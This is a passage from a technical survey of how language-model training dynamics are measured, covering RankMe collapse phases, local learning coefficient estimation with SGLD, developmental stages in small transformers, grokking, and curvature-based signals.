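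They also report that SciQ accuracy correlates negatively with RankMe, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.89 in the five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B. I would not put much weight on these numbers.

SciQ accuracy rises in both phases, while RankMe rises in one and falls in the other, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. The reported p-values imply about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model and assume that neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are independent, which they aren't.

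Li and colleagues' intervention on the finished models is more informative. When they kept only the ten largest directions of Pythia-1B's hidden states, SciQ accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. When they removed those ten directions and kept all the others, accuracy was 0.849. They conclude that a measure should cover the full spectrum, which seems right. But the result is also evidence against RankMe as a measure of what the task requires, because RankMe can evidently change a lot while accuracy stays about the same. On a power-law spectrum with $\alpha=1$ in 2,048 dimensions, deleting the ten largest directions would raise RankMe from about 280 to about 770.

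Li and colleagues propose an explanation for the phases using a toy model, a linear network that sorts inputs into classes. In this model, compression followed expansion only when some classes were more frequent than others, the network had fewer dimensions than classes, and the loss was cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining. Frequent classes separate first, and rare ones then have to reuse the existing directions. They show mathematically that each singular value grows in proportion to its current size, $|\dot{s}_i| \propto s_i$, but compression also requires the leading direction to grow at a faster relative rate. If every singular value grew by the same factor, the shares $p_i$ and RankMe would stay the same. The explanation is plausible because language models meet all three conditions, but the toy model has no attention or nonlinear layers.

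The pattern looks fairly stable. It persisted when Li and colleagues changed the number of samples and the sequence length (in OLMo 2 1B), the data set, and the layer. But they computed their error bars by repeating the measurement on different subsets of text, and had no repeat training runs. They describe their findings as mainly correlational. The PolyPythias runs would allow a test of the pattern across seeds, at sizes up to 410M parameters.

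### Collapse during loss plateaus

A related collapse occurs in much smaller models. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. The loss plateaued for a while and then dropped suddenly.

During the plateau, the model got the first output right and tended to repeat one token for the rest. Its hidden states at those other positions became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity rose to about 0.95 early in training and fell as the model improved. Between steps 50 and 150, attention was already shifting toward the correct positions while the loss barely moved.

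They linked the collapse to attention by intervening on the model. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, similarity peaked at about 0.6 and the model learned faster. Reducing that attention prolonged the plateau and the collapse. Starting the model with the attention weights and embeddings of a trained network almost entirely removed the plateau, but starting it with the trained feed-forward layer did not help.

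Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same thing in language models. They had each checkpoint generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions and compared the hidden states behind those tokens. In Pythia models of four sizes between 14M and 2.8B, average similarity began between 0.4 and 0.65 and passed 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo 2 7B, it was about 0.93 at the earliest available checkpoint (step 150) and 0.43 at the next (step 600). Many of the early outputs were a single repeated token, such as a line break. This repetition could by itself make the hidden states similar, because the model's inputs are nearly identical, but the results were much the same when the tokens came from random sampling.

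High cosine similarity and low RankMe are different properties, though. The cloud in the centring example, with a shared offset of length 30, has an average cosine similarity of 0.9 and a centred RankMe of 100. Gopalani and Hu compared tokens within one generated answer, while Li and colleagues compared the final tokens of thousands of separate texts. The two collapses happen at a similar stage and may have a common cause, but neither measurement can replace the other.

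### Training as a path through a phase diagram

Song and colleagues place each document, at each layer, on a map with two coordinates. One is the participation ratio of the hidden states within the document. The other, $u$, measures how easy the document is to tell apart from others:

$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the document's average hidden state and the average over the other documents, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance within the document. As a document passes through the layers, it traces a path on the map.

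Song and colleagues first drew the map from 96 long documents, using eight trained models and 156 networks with random weights in their layers. In the trained models, the paths settle in a central region, which they call the working phase. In most of the random networks, the paths drift toward the edges, where the documents' states either collapse or turn into noise. They then placed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on this map. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the central region jumped from almost zero to a large majority.

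The result is striking, but there is no Pythia checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps. The share of states inside a boundary can also jump when the states themselves move smoothly across it, as with all-or-nothing test scores. Song and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second quantity, "inertia", which estimates how much each layer's movement on the map continues that of the layer before. It doesn't depend on a boundary, and it fell from about 0.54 to about −0.04 over the same interval. A third quantity, the rate at which neighbouring paths draw together, turned positive without a jump.

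Step 0 is an awkward exception because 89% of the deep-layer states already lie in the central region at initialization. Song and colleagues assign this checkpoint to the drifting phase because its paths are still moving in a constant direction and only pass through the region. That is reasonable, but it means position on the map isn't enough to identify the phase.

Song and colleagues consider the transition consistent with the formation of induction heads, but the timing matches only loosely. Pythia-1.4B had already made its jump by step 512, when copying was still near zero in the five smaller Pythia runs that Howe measured. Previous-token heads had begun to form by then, so they may be a better candidate, but comparing models of different sizes can't settle this.

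The participation ratio in Pythia-1.4B drops sharply, recovers, and falls again late in training, much like RankMe in the work of Li and colleagues. This similarity suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one formula or to last tokens, but it doesn't show that another run would behave the same way, because both groups used the same published training run.

### Separating the first phase from learning-rate warmup

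Li and colleagues named their first phase "warmup" because it coincides with the rise in the learning rate. The best evidence that a collapse can happen without this rise is the small transformer, which Gopalani and Hu trained at a constant learning rate. In Pythia-1.4B, the jump on the phase diagram comes when the learning rate is still between 18% and 36% of its peak, which suggests that recovery can happen before warmup ends. But these results concern cosine similarity and position on the phase diagram, and the warmup schedule could still determine how far RankMe drops and how long the drop lasts.

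Existing checkpoints can't settle the question, because every Pythia run has the same warmup length. Training the 70M model again with a longer warmup could. If warmup lasts $T$ steps, the learning rates up to step $s \le T$ add up to roughly

$$\sum_{k=1}^{s}\eta(k) \approx \eta_{\text{peak}}\,\frac{s^2}{2T}$$

Suppose a researcher doubles $T$ and finds the step where RankMe is lowest. If the minimum depends on how much text the model has been trained on, it should occur at the same step as before. If it depends on the summed learning rate, it should occur about 1.4 times as late, and if it depends on the end of warmup, twice as late. With a checkpoint every ten steps and a few seeds, these outcomes should be easy to tell apart.

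### What a phase says about one ability

Knowing which phase the whole model is in helps very little in predicting when any single ability appears. SciQ and TriviaQA accuracy changed differently during the same phases. The direction of RankMe doesn't reliably show whether the model is improving either, since it falls early on, when the model produces loops, and again during compression, when its answers improve. Li and colleagues saw it fall again after pretraining, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That training made the model more likely to solve a mathematics problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256.

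There is also an arithmetical reason. Suppose a new ability adds one direction to the hidden states, with a share $\varepsilon$ of the total variance. If the entropy was $S$ before, it becomes

$$S' = (1-\varepsilon)S - \varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

Adding a direction with 0.1% of the variance raises a RankMe of 281 to 282. Adding one with 1% of the variance leaves RankMe almost unchanged, because the effects of the extra direction and the greater concentration of variance cancel out. A change that small would be hidden by the two- to threefold expansion happening at the same time. Using only inputs that require the ability would give the new direction a larger share of the variance. A later section examines whether RankMe measured separately for each task changes before the ability appears.

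## Estimating the local learning coefficient in small models

RankMe summarizes a model's hidden states on a chosen set of texts. The local learning coefficient (LLC) instead describes the loss around a checkpoint's weights, including the degenerate directions that curvature does not capture. Estimating the LLC requires a random sampler, is sensitive to several of the sampler's settings, and takes far more computation than a forward pass.

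### The volume law

Suppose the loss has a local minimum at the weights $w^*$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the volume follows

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the examples below, $m$ is 1, so the logarithm drops out. The law comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which different weights can give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a complexity measure for neural networks.

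Three small losses show how it works:

- For $\ell = w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ when $|w| \le \epsilon^{1/2}$. That interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2.
- For $\ell = w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/4. If the permitted loss falls by a factor of 100, this interval shrinks by a factor of 3.2, compared with 10 for $w^2$.
- For $\ell = (u+v)^2$, the low-loss settings form a strip along the line $u=-v$. Its width is $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ and its length within any fixed neighbourhood hardly depends on $\epsilon$, so the LLC is again 1/2, although there are two weights.

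If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, the LLC is $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ can serve as an effective number of parameters. The three examples have 1, 1 and 2 parameters, but their effective numbers are 1, 1/2 and 1. In the second, the weight affects the loss so weakly near the minimum that it counts as half a parameter. In the third, the data constrain only the sum of the two weights, so together they count as one.

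The LLC does not measure curvature either. The low-loss interval of $100w^2$ is a tenth as long as that of $w^2$, but both shrink at the same rate as the loss threshold falls, so both LLCs are 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing a low LLC as a broad valley.

Real networks have many degenerate directions, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives several examples. If all the weights into a unit are zero, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. A model can gain or lose degenerate directions as it forms or drops internal structure, which is one reason to expect the LLC to change during training.

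The Bayesian transitions described earlier are another. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, approximately

$$F \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on those examples. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but an LLC that is 10 higher. The learner prefers the simpler region until $0.01n = 10\ln n$, at about 9,100 examples, and then switches. For ordinary training, this is only an analogy.

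### The estimator and its sampler

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much their loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

The average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how tightly it stays near the checkpoint. Without localization, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the estimator returns the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

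To draw the weights, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla \ell_m(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\xi_t$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size, $\ell_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ examples, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 for each weight. The update printed in Hoogland and colleagues' paper lacks the minus sign, so code copied from it would move the weights toward higher loss.

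Localization changes the answer. In a direction with curvature $k$, where the exact contribution to the LLC is 1/2, the estimator returns

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta k}{n\beta k + \gamma}$$

With $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, among the settings Hoogland and colleagues give for their language model, a direction with a curvature of 4.6 contributes only half of what it should to the LLC estimate, and shallower directions contribute even less. In theory, the LLC does not depend on curvature, but the estimate can rise during training simply because many shallow directions become steeper.

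Checkpoints are another source of error, because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. On a uniform slope with gradient $g$, the sampler drifts downhill and the estimate is $-(n\beta\lVert g\rVert)^2/\gamma$, which is negative. Stronger localization reduces this error but increases the previous one. Hoogland and colleagues get stable estimates throughout training when localization is strong enough, but they call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and also criticizes the many passes over the data that SGLD estimators need. It proposes directly measuring the local volume in which the model's predictions change by no more than a set limit, which does not require a minimum of the loss.

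### Choosing the settings

1. Set aside data for the sampler and use it at every checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed each time, so that every checkpoint gets the same noise and the same batches. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape, but it can hide how noisy the estimates are, so it is worth repeating a few checkpoints with other seeds.

2. Choose the inverse temperature. The theoretical default is $\beta = 1/\ln n$. With a million examples this makes $n\beta$ about 72,000, which requires very small steps and turns an error of 0.01 nats in the average loss into an error of about 720 in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues therefore base it on the batch size, with $n\beta = m/\ln m$, or 21.7 for a batch of 100.

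3. Make the localization as weak as possible without letting the sampler escape to a lower-loss region. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives much the same rule: the sampled region should be large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but should not include neighbouring minima.

4. Make the step size large enough for the estimate to settle, but not so large that the chain blows up. In a direction with curvature $k$, the update is stable only if $\delta(n\beta k+\gamma) < 4$, and when this product is small the chain settles in about $2/(\delta(n\beta k+\gamma))$ steps. With $\delta = 0.001$ and the values above, flat directions settle in about 20 steps, and directions with a curvature above 180 are unstable.

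5. Run several chains for many times the settling time and discard the start of each one (the burn-in).

6. Sweep these settings on a grid at the final checkpoint and look for a region where the estimate barely changes. Then try the chosen values on some earlier checkpoints, because Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning. Use the same values for the whole curve.

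7. Plot the running estimate against sampler steps for each chain. A healthy trace rises and levels off. If it is still rising at the end, the step size is too small or the chain too short. An explosion means the step size is too large. If the trace turns downward, the chain has probably escaped to a better region and needs stronger localization. A true LLC lies between 0 and $d/2$, so any estimate outside that range is wrong.

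Published settings vary widely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the LLC of a small network that learns addition modulo 53, with settings chosen from a five-by-five grid.

| | Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | Regression model, Hoogland and colleagues | Modular addition, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | Deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
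| Step size $\delta$ | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | Varied |
| $n\beta$ | 21.7 | About 67 | 2 | About 72,000 |
| Localization $\gamma$ | 100 in the text, 200 in a table | About 67 | 5 | 1 |
| Chains | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Length | 200 steps each | 5,000 steps each, first 1,000 discarded | 500 samples | 50,000 steps, first 45,000 discarded |

Because the settings differ so much, LLCs from different studies can't be compared. Only the shape of a curve measured with fixed settings is informative. Estimating that curve can take much more compute than training the model. Hoogland and colleagues used about 6 GPU-hours to train their two-layer language model and about 200 to estimate its LLC across checkpoints. With fewer chains, later runs took about 2 hours each on Google's TPU chips.

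### Testing samplers on networks with known answers

For most networks nobody can compute the exact LLC, so a sampler's errors are hard to detect. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this problem by using deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs mathematicians have worked out. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step in between. They can represent only what a single matrix can, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so their minima are highly degenerate. The main tests covered networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

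All five samplers gave an accurate average estimate at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of estimates diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. Two preconditioned samplers scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and, in the larger networks, ranked LLCs more reliably. Rank matters more than the absolute value when following one model through training.

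Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to see. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude beyond $d/2$, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually, with no obvious warning. They also compared the RMSProp version with plain SGLD on one attention head in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile. The RMSProp version gave consistent curves across step sizes and returned invalid numbers when the steps were too large. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves and can return plausible but wrong values. Nobody knows the exact LLC of that head, so the RMSProp curves could be consistent but still wrong.

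In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, both preconditioned samplers overestimated the LLC at less degenerate minima, where plain SGLD was accurate. Plain SGLD underestimated it at the most degenerate minima. An LLC curve could therefore bend partly because the sampler's error changes as the model moves between regions of different degeneracy. Running two samplers on the same checkpoints would be a sensible check, though agreement in deep linear networks doesn't guarantee agreement in transformers, which can have other forms of degeneracy.

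### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues provide the clearest case in language modelling. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. They trained it for 50,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, but used only every hundredth step for most of the analysis. That still leaves about 85 checkpoints within the stage when induction heads form, far more than Pythia offers. The learning rate was constant, so warmup can't explain the changes.

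To divide training into stages, they smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. The curve's maxima and minima occur at the same steps on a linear or a logarithmic time axis. But a curve that slows down and then continues in the same direction may never become completely flat, so whether the slowdown counts as a boundary can depend on the axis, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for flatness.

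| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It begins to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | None |

The first boundary is well supported. At about step 900, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for a model that sees only the current token. Removing the model's information about token positions made almost no difference to the loss before then, but increasingly raised it afterward.

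The match is looser in the middle stages. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token throughout stages 3 and 4, and the heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun reading from one another's outputs in stage 2. The LLC fell during stage 3, so by this measure the model became simpler while half of the induction circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible but do not establish the cause.

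Stage 5 covers two-thirds of the training run, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in behaviour or structure that would explain it. The model may have changed in ways they did not measure, or the LLC may have drifted for reasons unrelated to any new ability. When they repeated the run with five seeds, they found the first four stages in every run, but in three runs the last stage split in two. They draw no conclusions from the split because the estimates are noisy this late in training.

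They also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form an induction circuit. It reached its best score on adjacent token pairs at step 900 too, but its LLC had an additional boundary at about step 400, followed by a drop that they did not closely investigate. An LLC boundary can therefore occur without an induction circuit forming, and the event behind it may be unknown.

This model learned from natural text, so text alone can't explain why signals are faint in larger models. The model has about a twentieth as many parameters as the smallest model in the main Pythia suite, no feed-forward layers and probably far fewer skills. Its few big changes happen largely one after another, and each is large enough to affect the LLC of the whole network. In a larger model, many smaller changes could overlap and leave no plateau between them. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary also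 makes the plateau at the end of stage 1 more prominent, since each pair of tokens occurs more often.

### The LLC of a single attention head

Researchers can estimate a refined LLC for one component by having the sampler vary only that component's weights. This can show which component has changed, which the whole model's LLC can't. They can also compute the loss on a particular kind of text to see how complex the component is for that text.

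*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies this method to the same kind of two-layer model. The curves for individual heads start out alike and then separate according to what each head learns. By the end of training, induction heads and bracket-matching heads have lower refined LLCs than heads that memorize common token sequences. This makes sense because a general copying rule constrains the weights less than a long list of phrases does.

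A head with a low refined LLC can still be important, since an induction head can be simple and have a major effect on predictions. The refined LLC is more useful for detecting when a head begins to differ from the others than for judging its importance. A later section covers related measures of how components respond to shifts in the data.

### In-context linear regression

The second model that Hoogland and colleagues studied is small enough to compare with a known optimal solution. It has two transformer layers, including feed-forward layers, and 51,717 parameters. Each input contains up to eight pairs $(x_k, y_k)$, where $x_k$ is a list of four numbers and

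$$y_k = t\cdot x_k + \text{noise}$$

The hidden list $t$ changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints over the model's 500,000 training steps.

The LLC again divided training into five stages. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to give answers close to zero, the best guess if the earlier pairs are ignored. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use those pairs. Over the next two stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, the LLC fell markedly, and the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The last stage showed no significant change.

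During the long decline, many scaling weights in the final normalization layer shrank to nearly zero. The later weights applied to those dimensions then had little effect on the loss, and each weight that can change without affecting the loss at all can lower the LLC by up to 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the decline. Training used no weight decay or other explicit regularizer that would push the weights toward zero.

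The five-stage division recurred in all five seeds with little variation. Two of the four boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC adds only the other two. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one. They began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. The learning rate rose for the first half of training and fell for the second, but it peaked near step 250,000, far from any of the boundaries.

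In both models, the LLC rises during some important changes and falls during others. The simplest Bayesian account, in which training trades greater complexity for lower loss, predicts only rises. Watching only for increases would have missed the third stage of the language model and the two stages of decline here.

### Grokking as a move between basins

A falling LLC has a clearer interpretation in grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) treats the memorized and general solutions as separate basins in the loss landscape, both with almost no training loss. The memorizing basin has the higher LLC. The free-energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner will eventually favour the basin with the lower LLC when two basins have equal loss.

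They derived exact LLCs for a small network that learns addition modulo $p$. It has $K$ hidden units, and each unit squares its input. A unit has $2p$ incoming weights and $p$ outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by $a$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $a^2$ changes nothing, so one direction per unit is free. For a typical solution in a network that isn't extremely wide, this gives

$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

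With $p=97$, each unit contributes 145 to the LLC. A solution that effectively uses 60 distinct units out of 100 would have an LLC of 8,700 instead of 14,500, provided those 60 are in a typical arrangement. Under this formula, a lower LLC can therefore reflect fewer units in use.

Cullen and colleagues report that LLC curves estimated from the training data track the onset of generalization and correlate with the severity of grokking across training settings. They note that the theory can rank the basins, so a lower LLC could explain why training ends at the general solution, but that the timing of the move depends on the optimizer. The number of training examples also stays fixed during grokking, so the switch isn't the Bayesian one that occurs as examples accumulate.

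### A superposition test with 20 seeds

All these results come from networks that went through a transition. In an informal test described in an online forum post, a researcher also estimated the LLC where no transition was expected. The test used a toy model of superposition, a network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses sparse inputs into two dimensions, and the transition is a late jump in the effective rank of its weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00.

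Of 20 runs that differed only in seed, about a quarter showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. The researcher then changed the input sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps just two features and makes no transition, but the LLC drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, the setting used for the 20 runs.

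The post concludes that LLC drift does not track the formation of circuits, which is too strong a claim to rest on one informal test of a tiny network without peer review. Changing the sparsity also changes the loss, so a threefold difference in drift between two settings may not reflect a threefold difference in signal, and sampler settings tuned for one may not suit the other. The post's result for clean jumps also suggests that the LLC does respond to the event. Still, the test shows why a large change in the LLC is weak evidence by itself. A study that uses such a change to date an event should also measure how much the LLC moves in comparable runs where the event cannot occur, and should use enough seeds to estimate how often the event happens.

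## Reading curvature and weight updates from checkpoints

Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes thousands of sampling steps per checkpoint. Measuring curvature takes less computation, and a weight update is the difference between two saved checkpoints. But curvature and weight updates both depend heavily on the optimizer's settings, so in pretraining it is hard to tell from them what the model is learning.

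### The largest Hessian eigenvalue

The Hessian of Pythia-70M has about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries, far too many to store. Its largest eigenvalue, often called the sharpness, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Researchers can find it without forming the matrix, because they only need products of the Hessian with a vector $v$. Such a product is the change in the gradient along $v$:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(w+\epsilon v)-\nabla\ell(w-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

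Automatic differentiation gives the exact product for roughly the cost of a few gradients.

The simplest method, power iteration, starts from a random $v$, multiplies it by the Hessian $H$, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 9 and their components start out equal, the second component is still 35% of the first after 10 rounds, but only 0.5% after 50. The largest eigenvalue is then $v^\top Hv$. The Lanczos method keeps the directions from all the rounds and projects $H$ onto them, which gives a small matrix whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of $H$, usually after fewer multiplications by $H$ than power iteration needs.

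Measuring curvature is still difficult for large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) notes that the fast attention code used in modern training typically doesn't support second derivatives, and that the measurement methods can take hundreds of iterations or fail to converge. Most earlier studies therefore used models of around 10 million parameters.

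Their alternative, critical sharpness, needs only forward passes. It equals $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which a step from the checkpoint along the optimizer's update direction increases the loss. They bracket $\eta_c$ by doubling or halving the learning rate, then refine the estimate by bisection. The whole search takes five or six forward passes.

Critical sharpness and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can change at different times. For a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It can therefore jump when the gradient turns toward a direction that already had high curvature. In a small image classifier trained on the full data set at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed nearly flat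 and then rose abruptly.

Adam's update depends on running averages of past gradients, so a researcher who has only the weights from a published checkpoint must rebuild those averages or use a direction other than Adam's update.

### Curvature follows the learning rate

In a direction with curvature $k$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta k$ at each step, so it diverges if $k$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In practice, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise during training to about this threshold and then hover there. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the hovering the edge of stability. Adam has a similar threshold for a Hessian rescaled the way Adam rescales gradients.

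Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness in small GPT-style models fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while it was constant, and rose when it decayed. They then measured critical sharpness on the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. It fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and a shorter second stage on curated text. The learning rate was falling all that time, so they had expected the rise.

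This makes sharpness a poor signal of events in pretraining. Sharpness changes with the learning rate, and when the learning rate is constant, the optimizer can hold sharpness near the threshold no matter what the model is learning.

### Early warnings in grokking

The case for curvature as a precursor is stronger in grokking. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures the "commutator defect", which is related to the Hessian but doesn't require any of its eigenvalues. From one checkpoint, Xu takes a gradient step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, goes back, and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two endpoints, divided by the lengths of the two first steps. For small steps,

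$$\mathcal{D} \approx \frac{\lVert H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient on a batch and $H$ the Hessian. If the loss has no curvature, the order of the steps makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu's alarm goes off when the median over five pairs of batches exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value.

Xu tested it on two tasks. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a model trained on only 50 strings reads a string of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each position. The models have 1.5 million and 150,000 parameters, respectively.

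On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of them, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never went off in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, all after the alarm, by 200 to 65,000 steps. Earlier work by Xu on modular arithmetic found leads of 600 to 1,600 steps.

The alarm is a poor predictor of when grokking will happen. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, it went off at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a power law in which the lead (the grokking time minus the alarm time) grows slightly faster than the grokking time, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on SCAN. The close fit is unsurprising, because all the SCAN alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. Even if the alarm always came at step 1,000, the lead would follow the grokking time closely, and the fitted exponent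 would still be above 1.

Another problem is that the formula divides by the lengths of both gradients. With fixed curvature, the defect doubles whenever the gradients halve, and gradients tend to shrink as a model memorizes its training set. Some of the rise may therefore come from memorization. The controls, which had no weight decay and did not grok, also suggest this. Xu reports that the defect in such runs on modular arithmetic still grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold rise that forms part of the alarm. The Dyck controls differed from the runs that grokked in the defect's direction. Shortly before grokking, the defect overlapped two to three times as much with the directions the weights were using as with random ones, while in the controls the two overlaps were about equal. This measure might make a better alarm, but Xu compared the runs at only one learning rate.

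Xu also intervened during training. A one-time push that increased the defect made a Dyck model grok at about step 1,500 instead of 2,900, but the same kind of push prevented grokking on SCAN and had no effect on modular arithmetic. Repeatedly adding small amounts of noise brought SCAN grokking forward to step 8,500. Runs without intervention grokked between steps 9,500 and 17,500, so the gain over the fastest of them is smaller than the spread between seeds. When Xu restricted the gradient to directions in which the weights had already moved, grokking was delayed or prevented on all three tasks. This supports Xu's claim that grokking requires movement outside those directions, though removing most of the available directions would probably slow many kinds of learning.

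### Dead directions as a cheaper relative of the LLC

Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, try to measure degeneracy without the LLC's sampler. They call a direction dead if the Fisher information along it goes to zero at the minimum. The Fisher information measures how strongly small weight changes in that direction alter the predictions. If the loss rises as $t^{2k}$ at distance $t$ from the minimum, the Fisher information shrinks as $t^{2(k-1)}$, and the direction contributes $1/(2k)$ to the LLC. For $w^4$, $k$ is 2 and the contribution is 1/4, as in the earlier example.

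They take three measurements at a chosen layer:

- the smallest singular value of the matrix of hidden states, which needs one forward pass
- the smallest positive eigenvalue of the covariance of the gradients at that layer, one gradient per example
- the sum of the logarithms of all the positive eigenvalues of that covariance, a kind of volume

For comparison, their LLC estimates took 4,400 forward and backward passes per checkpoint.

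Shirodkar and Narayanan first used 14 small linear networks with known LLCs. All three measurements ranked the networks well, with absolute correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, and the LLC estimate reached 0.98. However, the network's hidden width multiplied by the rank of the target matrix reached 0.99, so they treat the ranking only as a sanity check. Counting dead directions is a harder test. In theory, the volume should shrink two, three or four times as fast when two, three or four directions die as when one does. They measured ratios of 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0. The smallest eigenvalue can show that a direction is dying but not how many are.

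In small transformers trained on modular addition, the measurements correlated with model width (0.62 to 0.96), while the LLC estimate stayed flat even with nine times the sampling. However, width is only a rough stand-in for complexity. The predicted shrinkage rates did not hold for networks trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and cross-entropy, the usual combination for language models, and Shirodkar and Narayanan did not test pretraining. For now, the forward-pass measurement is best used to choose which checkpoints should get a full LLC estimate.

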